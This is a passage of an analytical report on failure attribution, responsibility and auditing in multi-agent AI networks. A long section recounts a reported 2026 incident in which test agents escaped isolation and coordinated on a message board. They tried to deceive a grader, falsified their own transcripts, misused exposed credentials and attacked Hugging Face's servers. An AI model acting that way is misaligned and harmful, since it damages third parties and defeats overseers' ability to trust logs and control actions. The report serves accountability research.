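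Tibebu and Shemtaga describe their theorem as the first impossibility result in AI governance. Related results about group decisions in general are slightly older. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that a group can avoid diffuse responsibility only through an "elected dictatorship", in which the members choose one of themselves to decide alone. With only two members, one must simply be the dictator. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) shows that, when everyone has perfect information, elected dictatorships are also the only arrangements that rule out outcomes for which no single member is responsible.

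These results don't depend on autonomy scores, and they fit the insurer's voting rule better. If the three checking agents chose one of themselves to decide each claim, the insurer would always know whose approval led to a payment. But it would wrongly pay 5% of inflated claims, compared with about 0.7% under the two-vote rule if the agents err independently.

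## Finding the agent that caused a failure

When the insurer pays for a bumper that nobody replaced, its records show which agents approved the claim but not why they approved it. Four obstacles can keep an investigator from finding out.

### Four obstacles to seeing one agent's part

A language model's internals are a vast set of numbers that don't directly show why it approved a claim. Its written answer is an imperfect substitute because it can leave out information the model holds. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave small models the logs of failed runs and asked which step had caused the failure. One model with 7 billion parameters named the right step in at most 14% of the short logs. A simple classifier that read the same model's internal activations found the right step in 48%. The classifier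 had trained on labelled examples, so the gap may overstate how much information the model's answers left out. The experiment also examined the internals of the model that judged the logs, not those of the agents that failed in them.

Agents may also not share their state with one another. Under the A2A protocol, a repair firm's agent doesn't have to share its plans or tools, so the insurer may never receive them. But a written plan is plain text, unlike a model's internals, and the repair firm could hand it over if a contract or a court required it.

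Sometimes nobody has kept the record needed to trace a failure. Many logs store what each agent wrote but not the input it was responding to. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 failures logged this way and judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of them. Failed runs often finish without an error message (*MAESTRO*, 2026), so an operator may not realise that the record is worth saving.

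Finally, it may be unclear which agent acted. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) uses a notation in which the author of a log entry can be undefined. An entry can also carry the wrong name, as when agents in Anthropic's shared codebase disguised malicious code as another agent's. Signed records would help with this kind of misattribution. Sometimes, though, no agent is at fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises investigators to rule out the test and the surrounding software first, since a crash in the checking program can look like an agent's mistake.

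Most of the research below avoids two of these obstacles because it uses logs from a single system, in which the agents have names and the investigator can read the whole conversation. An investigator piecing together records from several firms would usually have less information.

### The decisive error

Failure attribution is the task of finding which agent, at which step, caused a network to fail. Much of the later work uses the definition in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). An agent's mistake at a given step is a *decisive error* if correcting it would have made the failed run succeed, with all earlier steps unchanged and later steps allowed to adjust. When several mistakes qualify, the failure is attributed to the earliest one.

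In symbols, let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ be the same run after someone corrects agent i's action at step t. The pair (i, t) is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0,

and the right answer is the pair with the smallest t. *Agent accuracy* is the share of failures for which a method names the right agent. *Step accuracy* is the share for which it names the exact step, which is usually harder because one agent may act dozens of times.

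Looking for the decisive error is the but-for test with a rule for breaking ties, and it fails in the same way under overdetermination. When all three checking agents approve the bumper, none of their votes is a decisive error, because changing any one of them would not change the outcome. The repair firm's false claim is a decisive error, but the insurer's logs don't record what led to it.

Chen and colleagues identify the responsible agent differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a fact-checking agent fails to catch it. Under the definition above, the decisive error is the invention. Chen and colleagues would choose the failed check, because the run was still recoverable until then. Two investigators who agree on everything that happened could therefore name different agents.

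### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 systems, to test methods of failure attribution. The agents were trying to answer questions that required web searches, files or calculations. In 126 of the runs, a program assembled a team of agents for each question, and the logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and their logs have 5 to 130 steps.

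Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the agent most responsible, the step and the reason, and noted whether they were certain. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. This took 84 hours in total, and each expert was uncertain about 15% to 30% of their cases. They judged what a correction would have achieved without rerunning the systems.

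The researchers then asked GPT-4o to do the same job. It found the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It was best at finding the step where the mistake happened when it read one entry at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but it still found the right step only 14.2% of the time. These two scores are widely quoted, and they come from different methods. Both are averages over short and long logs, with and without access to the correct answer to the question. Averaged the same way, random guessing would find the right step 11.6% of the time, so the best method was barely better than chance. On the longest logs, step accuracy was close to zero.

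The results were more useful in aggregate. On the Magentic-One logs, all three methods tested correctly identified the web-browsing agent as most often at fault. An operator could use this to decide which agent to improve, but it would not help a customer find out why the insurer rejected a particular claim.

### Scores in late 2026

Scores have improved considerably since then, partly through better procedures. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) still used GPT-4o. Its method starts at the step where the failure becomes visible, traces backwards through the information that led to it, and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and GPT-4o judges which correction would have prevented the failure. On the long logs, without the correct answers,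 step accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 8.8% for the best of the three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried and 29.3% for the best later method in the comparison.

Tracing information is not always enough, because an agent can receive a correct fact and misread it. In one failed run, a program correctly found that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent read this as Honolulu and Quincy. Guo and colleagues therefore examine the points where one agent uses another's work and ask whether the receiving agent introduced, passed on or repaired an error. Their method uses Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers.

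Newer models help too. Zheng and colleagues simply asked Claude Opus 5 for the responsible step, and it was right in 35.7% of the long logs they tested. The older Opus 4.8 reached 39.3%, but the percentages fit a test set of only 28 long logs, so the difference would be a single log. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) combined a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with a procedure that follows handoffs and recurring names or numbers back from the final result. This found the exact step in 32.8% of the long logs, compared with only 3.4% when Sonnet 5.5 read the whole log at once.

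The table compares these results with some from other collections of failures. "Answer" means the method could see the correct answer to the task.

| Work | Judging model | Failures | What the method saw | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 58 long Who&When logs | Outputs | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | The same 58 | Outputs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
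| Guo and colleagues | Jev | The same 58 | Outputs | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Luo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The same 58 | Outputs and answer | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 28 of the long logs | Outputs | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 220 from three systems | Inputs, outputs, system design and answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | 1,140, averaging 156 steps | Outputs and tool results | 52.3% | 23.6% |
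| Guo and colleagues | Jev | 811 with an inserted error | Outputs | 84.0% | 80.9% |

Quite different methods and models all find the exact step that caused a failure about a third of the time on the long Who&When logs, but the best recent methods find it about half the time on the short logs.

Chen and colleagues show the effect of missing records most clearly. They recorded everything each agent received as well as what it wrote. Runs in the two systems with several agents averaged 20 to 29 model calls. When the researchers withheld the inputs and the description of the system, agent accuracy fell from 66% to 54% and step accuracy from 30% to 17%. Early mistakes were especially hard to find. In Magentic-One runs, the method located 8% of the decisive errors in the first third of the log and 52% of those in the last third.

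In longer runs, a mistake has more time to spread. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failures that average 156 steps. In one, an agent planning a trip recorded a hotel's price per night as the price for two nights. Other agents checked the budget and corrected a different sum, but the hotel price stayed wrong until the end. Across the collection, a median of 48 steps followed the decisive error. The method that was best at finding this error identified the correct step in 24.1% of cases and the correct agent in 51.1%. Always naming the role most often at fault for that type of task would have identified the correct agent in 40.3% of cases, only 10.8 percentage points fewer.

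The one very high score in the table comes from Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept those that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but real failures often contain several mistakes. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, the inserted step could be identified because it was the only one that did not match the system's own record of its instructions. They removed that record before testing. Part of the high score is due to short logs. For runs of more than seven agent steps, step accuracy fell to 56.1%, which is still well above the 31.0% for natural failures in the same system.

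### Rerunning a failure

Nearly all the methods in the table only read a finished log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that reading a log cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. They want investigators to restore the system to an earlier moment, change only the suspected cause and let it run again. Liao and colleagues' method ends with a similar step, but it uses a model to predict what would have happened instead of rerunning the system.

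Restoring a system accurately is difficult because a snapshot can leave out information that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original run, and when they failed 20% of the time, 20 did. Restored copies of the same state always matched one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have missed the problem. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it fixed the problem. A fixed program chose the actions in this test, and the final outcome never changed, so it is unclear how much such differences matter for real agents.

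Chen and colleagues reran parts of their failed systems, and step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. The insurer could do the same with its own four agents, but it would need the repair firm's help to rerun that firm's agent.

### Several defensible causes

All these scores assume that each failure has one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that this is often false. If a team of agents searches the web when it could have written a program, one expert may call that choice the mistake, while another may accept it and blame a later step.

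Three hired experts independently examined 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked the remaining 56.1%.

The experts disagreed partly because they could mark as many steps as they liked, and the researchers deliberately gave them no guidance on what a correct strategy would be. But LongRCA Bench used a strict definition and asked for one step, and pairs of its annotators still chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. They agreed on the responsible role in 66.1% of cases, and more than a third of the pairs chose steps over 20 apart. The experts who annotated the fuller logs of Chen and colleagues agreed more closely. Before discussing the uncertain cases, they reached 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1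 is perfect agreement. Better records may have helped, although the tasks and annotators were also different.

Instead of a single answer, In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them. They ask a model for its verdict several times, rank its answers in the same way and compare the two rankings. The score, called nDCG, gives more credit for placing widely marked steps near the top. In its simplest version, a step that r experts marked earns

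r / log₂(k + 1)

if the model puts it in position k. The total is then divided by the total for a perfect ranking.

Suppose all three experts mark step 4, two mark step 9 and one marks step 2. A perfect ranking has a total of 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 ≈ 4.76. A model that ranks step 9 first, then step 4 and step 2, gets a total of 2/1 + 3/1.58 + 1/2 ≈ 4.39, so its score is 4.39/4.76 ≈ 0.92. If the model were graded only on its first choice and only step 4 counted as correct, it would score zero.

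Under a version of the scoring that gives extra weight to steps all the experts marked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that earlier results were poor because of the benchmarks, not because the models lacked ability. This goes too far, because the new scores are on a different scale from the old ones, and 0.44 still leaves plenty of room for error. The experiment does support using several models, since combining models from different developers produced better rankings than any single model.

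An insurer could use a ranking to decide where to look first. The ranking would be less suitable for deciding how much each party should pay, because the number of experts who blame a step does not measure degree of responsibility or share of the loss. If two of three experts blame a supplier's agent, that does not mean the supplier caused two thirds of the damage.

### Failures of coordination

Some failures do not belong to any one agent. The best-known attempt to count them is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes as covering 1,642 logs from seven frameworks for building agent systems. It has 14 types of failure in three groups:

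- *System design* includes unclear roles and missing rules about when to stop.
- *Misalignment between agents* includes lost information and conflicting assumptions.
- *Verification* includes checks that nobody made or that an agent made badly.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that about 42% of failures concern system design and 37% concern misalignment between agents, which leaves about 21% for verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5% for the same groups. Roughly a third of failures are therefore coordination failures in the narrow sense of misalignment between agents. *ToMAS* (2026) also counts system design when it traces most failures to defects in specification and coordination rather than to weak models.

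The groups do not separate individual faults from shared ones very cleanly. The system design group also includes cases where an agent ignores an explicit instruction, which could equally be that agent's fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that MAST's labels come from reading finished logs, and that verification failures are also common in successful runs. The percentages therefore describe what went wrong in failed runs, which may not be what caused them to fail.

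Even so, MAST exposes a weakness in benchmarks that require annotators to blame a single agent. If a checking agent reports a doubtful date in a field that the payment agent never reads, an annotator has to blame one of the two, although the fault is in the handoff. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure and warns against treating automated labels as definitive explanations. In the unread-date example, the insurer connected the two agents, so it should explain the failure whichever agent the annotator blames.

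### Task failures and harm to other people

In all these benchmarks, a system fails when it gets its own task wrong. But a network can harm outsiders while doing what its operator wanted. Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish agents that fail through incompetence from agents that competently pursue their own goals with bad results for the whole. The GPT-4 agents that kept prices high succeeded at their task. With profit as the goal, Z would be 0 for such a run, so nobody would look for a decisive error.

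An investigator could redefine Z to equal 1 when customers pay too much. This would work for an inflated repair claim, where someone can identify the false statement and ask what would have happened without it. It would work less well for the pricing agents, because each price was a sensible response to earlier ones and correcting one of the 300 prices might have changed very little.

Other harms may be easier to trace than a wrong answer. If an agent emails a customer's bank details to a stranger, the leak has a definite time and sender, whereas a misread hotel price can go unnoticed for dozens of steps. We therefore can't use a step accuracy of one third to estimate how often investigators could trace harm suffered by outsiders. But accuracy this low makes it risky to let a model assign blame without further checks, especially when the records come from several firms.

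A wrong attribution also matters more when someone has to pay for the failure. A developer who suspects the wrong agent loses an afternoon, but a wrongly blamed supplier could lose a contract or a court case. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends storing a model's proposed attribution separately from the one a person signs. The insurer could do the same for disputed claims, so that a supplier who is blamed can question whoever signed the decision.

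## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack into software. The test agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The incident is a harder test of the argument about single-model tools than any of the experiments, because many agents interacted and the harm was real, but the agents may already have been unsafe on their own.

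Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results of an outside inquiry in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a test program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. About 95% of those in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate and never meant to release. The rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6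 Sol.

On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a shared internal system that supplied the agents with software. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there, and they soon worked out how to get the secret codes without doing the tasks. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the codes had been obtained, so the agents could have submitted them and passed. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that the grader would check, so they spent days trying to fool it. Many hoped to find information about the grader on Hugging Face.

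On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The attack began the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on July 12, many agents stopped running, including all eleven that the inquiry lists as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

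### How the investigators reconstructed events

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They could follow an idea from one agent to the next by matching each message to the agents that wrote and read it.

The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times, hiding each one and estimating it from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. However, the test gave more weight to stretches with many known times, and the worst estimate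 was about nine hours off.

The headline figure of over 70,000 messages and files is consistent with the inquiry's table of message types, which totals 70,288 messages and 5,161 files for July 7 to 13. Another passage gives a total of only about 63,000 messages, apparently because that total excludes automated logs and messages about coordination. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain, because it comes from a language model that read the transcripts and classified what each agent did.

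Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the reading. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One of them did not make clear that an agent had deceived Hugging Face. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but are not confident they would have noticed any.

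### Missing and false records

OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators tried to trace a sample of messages to the agents that wrote them, most of those agents were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then supplied a much fuller set for the third visit, which changed the findings considerably. Until then, the investigators had mistaken the name of one of the most important coordinators for a phase of a project, and had not known that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

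At least 96 transcripts, or over 7%, contain false entries, where the recorded result of a command is not the real one. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would be harder to notice. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the inquiry's findings unless those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received. Records that agents cannot alter unnoticed would have made the question easier to settle.

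Even the final set is missing just under 10% of the agents' activity on the board. The investigators also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

OpenAI, the company under inquiry, controlled much of the process. It defined the period to examine, agreed the questions in advance and could remove any non-public information from the final text. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. They say they noted anything important that OpenAI removed. They also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some decisions about the text. Their findings on what the agents did are still fairly strong, because they checked for themselves whether the data was complete.

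### What single-model tools would have shown

A model card for the internal research model could have included a warning. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and engaged in serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. But OpenAI found these trends only by looking back with improved tools, and no customer would have asked for a card for a model that was never going on sale.

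A system card for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been less useful because these agents ran without many of the released product's safeguards. OpenAI uses tests like ExploitGym to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so the incident happened while the company was gathering the kind of evidence that goes into a system card.

The most useful document might have described the shared software rather than a model. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, this software was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. If OpenAI had answered the fact sheet's question about abuse for this software, it might have discovered that agents it considered isolated could reach one another.

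An audit of a single agent would probably have found the cheating. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduced parts of the incident, found that agents attempted to cheat nearly every time. But an agent tested alone would have had no messages from other agents to answer. Although OpenAI had also tested the agents' isolated environment, the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI already had evidence about the network. An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents in a test that were using a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. Agents then overloaded the shared software on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board, and restarted the tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or its significance.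 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. Better documentation of the network might have helped, but someone also needed the duty and authority to act on it.

### Whether any agent was the cause

The but-for test would probably clear the agent that started the main board, even though that agent seems an obvious candidate for responsibility. This is a problem of preemption, because other agents had begun exchanging messages elsewhere about five hours earlier, and that exchange might have grown instead if there had been no main board.

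The agent that found the credentials also opened the first way into Hugging Face's servers, so it comes closer to being a decisive cause. Whether another agent would have done the same is unknown, but several discoveries in the incident could have been made by more than one agent. OpenAI reports that one agent confirmed a way to run commands on the servers but did not use it, and that another agent used it soon afterwards.

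While it was active, one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. But it mainly organised research into deceiving the grader and was not a leading coordinator of the attack.

The problem for an ordinary participant is overdetermination. If the other 699 agents would have attacked anyway, removing one changes very little. In the extreme case where any of the 700 could have carried out the whole attack alone, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1/700 under Chockler and Halpern's measure.

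If OpenAI had stopped the tests in June and not restarted them in July, this attack would almost certainly not have happened. Its decision to continue therefore passes the but-for test, even though hardly any agent's action clearly does.

### Who has to answer

OpenAI ran every agent, chose the tests and decided which safeguards to leave out, so it must explain itself whatever the agents' motives were. *Deviant Machines* (2026) points out that those motives are disputed, but that nobody disputes whose agents they were. Hugging Face thinks the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues found that most wanted to learn about the grader. OpenAI stresses that most already had the right code but believed it was not enough.

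Other parties also contributed. Hugging Face's software had flaws, some of its users had exposed their credentials, and the benchmark contained impossible tasks. These facts might matter for dividing the cost of the damage, but OpenAI still has a duty to explain.

Several forums are now asking for that explanation. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that a public interest law group has also sued OpenAI, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct.

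Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who focus on the behaviour of "rogue" agents rather than management's decisions may end up building the company's defence for it. The METR and Redwood inquiry illustrates the concern, although it did what it set out to do. Its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators could describe the software's behaviour in detail, but accountability in Bovens's sense concerns the company's conduct.

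### What the group added

There is good evidence that the agents influenced one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. One agent's reasoning included the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another that held back because attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, then joined the attack after a different agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

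The group could also do things that a lone agent could not. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but gave the others useful information, which a lone agent would not have been around to use. Sharing also reduced the effort needed to benefit from a discovery. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) observes that once the agents knew how to produce the secret codes, everyone on the board could get a correct answer with no effort. OpenAI concludes that the board let the agents do much more than any of them might have achieved alone.

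Wijk and colleagues, who are more careful, think that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached some of these milestones alone. But the agents searched for a general way to fool the grader and never found one, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Anderson also cites an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found about as many software flaws as independent ones with the same amount of computation. He expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where speed counts.

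Agents sometimes restrained each other too. One asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. A few agents refused to join the attack, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

The rival explanation is that safeguards were missing. OpenAI normally monitors much of its models' written reasoning, but not in these tests, and the models were less inclined than usual to refuse hacking tasks. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that attacks on outside infrastructure could become more than 100 times rarer when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The company also says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though that estimate may be generous because OpenAI improved its monitoring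 after learning what to look for. Still, if safeguards that work on one agent at a time could have prevented the attack, then single-agent methods could have dealt with the interaction.

The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that could not succeed honestly had a reason to look for another way, and Anderson suggests that they found the board while looking. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, and they were probably already willing to cheat. The figure of over 90% describes only these agents, and the proportion might have been much lower in a random sample.

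An event in May also counts against the view that the group was decisive. An agent in a training run needed a missing file and used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for it. OpenAI's report does not suggest that any other agent told it to. An agent could therefore go from a difficult task to misusing somebody's credentials without a large group, although the later attack went much further.

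Separating the two explanations would require running the same agents on the same tasks, with the same safeguards missing, both with and without a message board. Neither account reports such a comparison. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a small imitation with 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents per run, which learned of a board from one line in a configuration file. Of 35 agents that lacked a key for their task, 11 asked for it on the board, the first of them 62 seconds after the run began. None of the 233 agents that held keys opened the board, so no keys were shared. This suggests that agents needing something will readily use a board, but it provides little evidence about what makes them join an attack.

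On the present evidence, the attack was partly emergent, but many of the agents were already trying to cheat, so it was not a case of safe agents forming an unsafe network. The incident better supports the weaker claim that testing agents one at a time can badly underestimate what they will do together.

OpenAI's remedies address both explanations. The company writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the incident mainly as a security problem and later concluded that misaligned behaviour had driven it. To change the agents, OpenAI is training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. It is also isolating test environments more strictly and monitoring the reasoning of capable models during tests that involve tools. Isolation does not depend on knowing how each agent will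 behave, but only a company that controls the environment where the agents meet can use it.

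## Why an audit of a network goes out of date

An audit of a network can go out of date in many more ways than an audit of a single model. If someone had audited OpenAI's test setup in June 2026, they would have described shared software that the company rebuilt in early July, days before the attack on Hugging Face. Most audits go out of date less dramatically.

### What a dated audit certifies

A point-in-time audit shows only that a certain configuration produced certain results on certain tests on a certain date. The insurer's auditor might report that on 1 March the four agents, with their current instructions and tools, paid 0.7% of 2,000 inflated test claims. That doesn't mean they will pay the same share in June.

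*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) defines "temporal validity" as the period in which an audit result still correctly describes what users get when they call a model by name. Rules often set a fixed period without measuring how long results stay accurate. In New York City, for example, employers must commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year.

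After the insurer's audit, six things can change:

- *Weights.* A supplier retrains or replaces the model inside a checking agent.
- *Prompts.* The insurer's staff reword the agents' instructions, perhaps to speed up payments.
- *Tools.* The program that reads invoices starts to report totals without tax.
- *Memory.* A checking agent keeps notes on past claims and begins to trust a firm it has approved 50 times.
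- *Membership.* The insurer adds a checking agent, or a supplier goes out of business.
- *Partners.* The repair firms' agents learn which claims the insurer pays.

The insurer controls the prompts and which agents belong to the network. It has little control over the weights of the models it buys, and none over what the repair firms' agents learn.

Testing the network after every change would also miss some failures. Zhang and colleagues, who studied an agent that updated its own memory and instructions, point out that two stored updates can both be present throughout a test without interacting. A failure that they cause together appears only when a later task uses both.

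### The odds that nothing has changed

Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of changing in a given month, independently of the others. An audit of one agent then has a 90% chance of still describing it a month later. For a network of 20 agents, the chance that none has changed is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

At that rate, an audit of one agent has a 50% chance of going out of date within about six and a half months, and an audit of 20 agents within about ten days.

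The calculation assumes that agents change independently. If all 20 agents run on the same model, and updates to that model are the only source of change, they all change together. The chance that the audited configuration lasts the month is then 90% again. The calculation also covers only whether the configuration changes. Many changes are harmless, and some make a network safer.

A monthly rate of 10% is roughly realistic for at least one part of a network. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the official registry for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. Over 89 days, the registry grew from about 3,500 tool servers to about 19,000. Within 30 days, 11.9% of servers had a change to any part of their record, and 3.3% had a change to their description. For 20 random servers, the chance that no record changes in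 a month is therefore about 8%, and the chance that no description changes is about 51%. A record is only a server's public listing, so a tool's behavior can change while the record stays the same.

Bharti also found that compounding a daily rate of change can overstate how many servers change over a month. On a typical day, about 1.5% of records changed. Compounded over 30 days, that rate suggests that 36% of servers would change, three times the true share. The estimate was too high because the same few servers kept changing. The busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes, and three quarters never changed. An operator should therefore estimate the odds of change separately for each agent and tool, since one frequently updated part can account for most of the risk.

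### Models and tools that change after testing

Facchini gives the clearest measured example of an audit going out of date. In September 2025, Facchini gave four language models the same startup pitch thousands of times, varying only the founders' universities and their names, which signalled gender and origin. The models decided whether to invest and how much. Facchini planned to repeat the audit a year later, but by then three of the four models were no longer available. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the company hosting a DeepSeek model had withdrawn it from the service used for the audit.

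Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name. The prompts were identical, but the overall pattern of bias differed significantly between 2025 and 2026. Founders from elite universities still received more money, but their advantage shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. French names had an advantage of 0.30 over white American names in 2025 and none in 2026. The evidence is stronger for the overall pattern than for any single effect, because none of the nine effects passed the strictest test on its own.

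Replacing a model can shift a bias to an outcome that the old audit did not measure. DeepSeek's older model gave funded founders from elite universities about €30,000 more than other funded founders. Its successor gave them only about €9,000 more, but the gap between the two groups' funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who compared only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

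Still, every model favoured elite universities in every run. Facchini concludes that a whole class of models shares the bias, but that each measurement of it applies only to one model on one date. An old audit may therefore remain useful as a warning about the bias after its measurements have become inaccurate.

Customers may get little notice of such changes. The providers' stated notice periods ranged from none to six months, and in the two cases Facchini could check, the provider had promised six months and gave three. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model. In October 2026, Google began to answer requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a change it announced in a changelog. Behaviour can also change considerably in less than a year. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 two months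 apart under the same name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

The tools an agent uses also change, so the agent can get worse even if nobody has changed it. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, examined the version histories of 515 tool servers and found that 54.6% of the original tools had changed or disappeared by the latest version. They then had a language model make similar changes to 123 servers and gave agents the same tasks before and after. Scores fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding or altering tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant ones made little difference.

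A list of members may look more stable than the network is. Only 0.7% of the servers in Bharti's registry were missing at the end. But when Liu and colleagues tested remote servers on another platform every week, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a security survey in which 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days. These figures come from different collections and are not directly comparable, but an auditor should check that listed tools still respond.

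### Drift without any update

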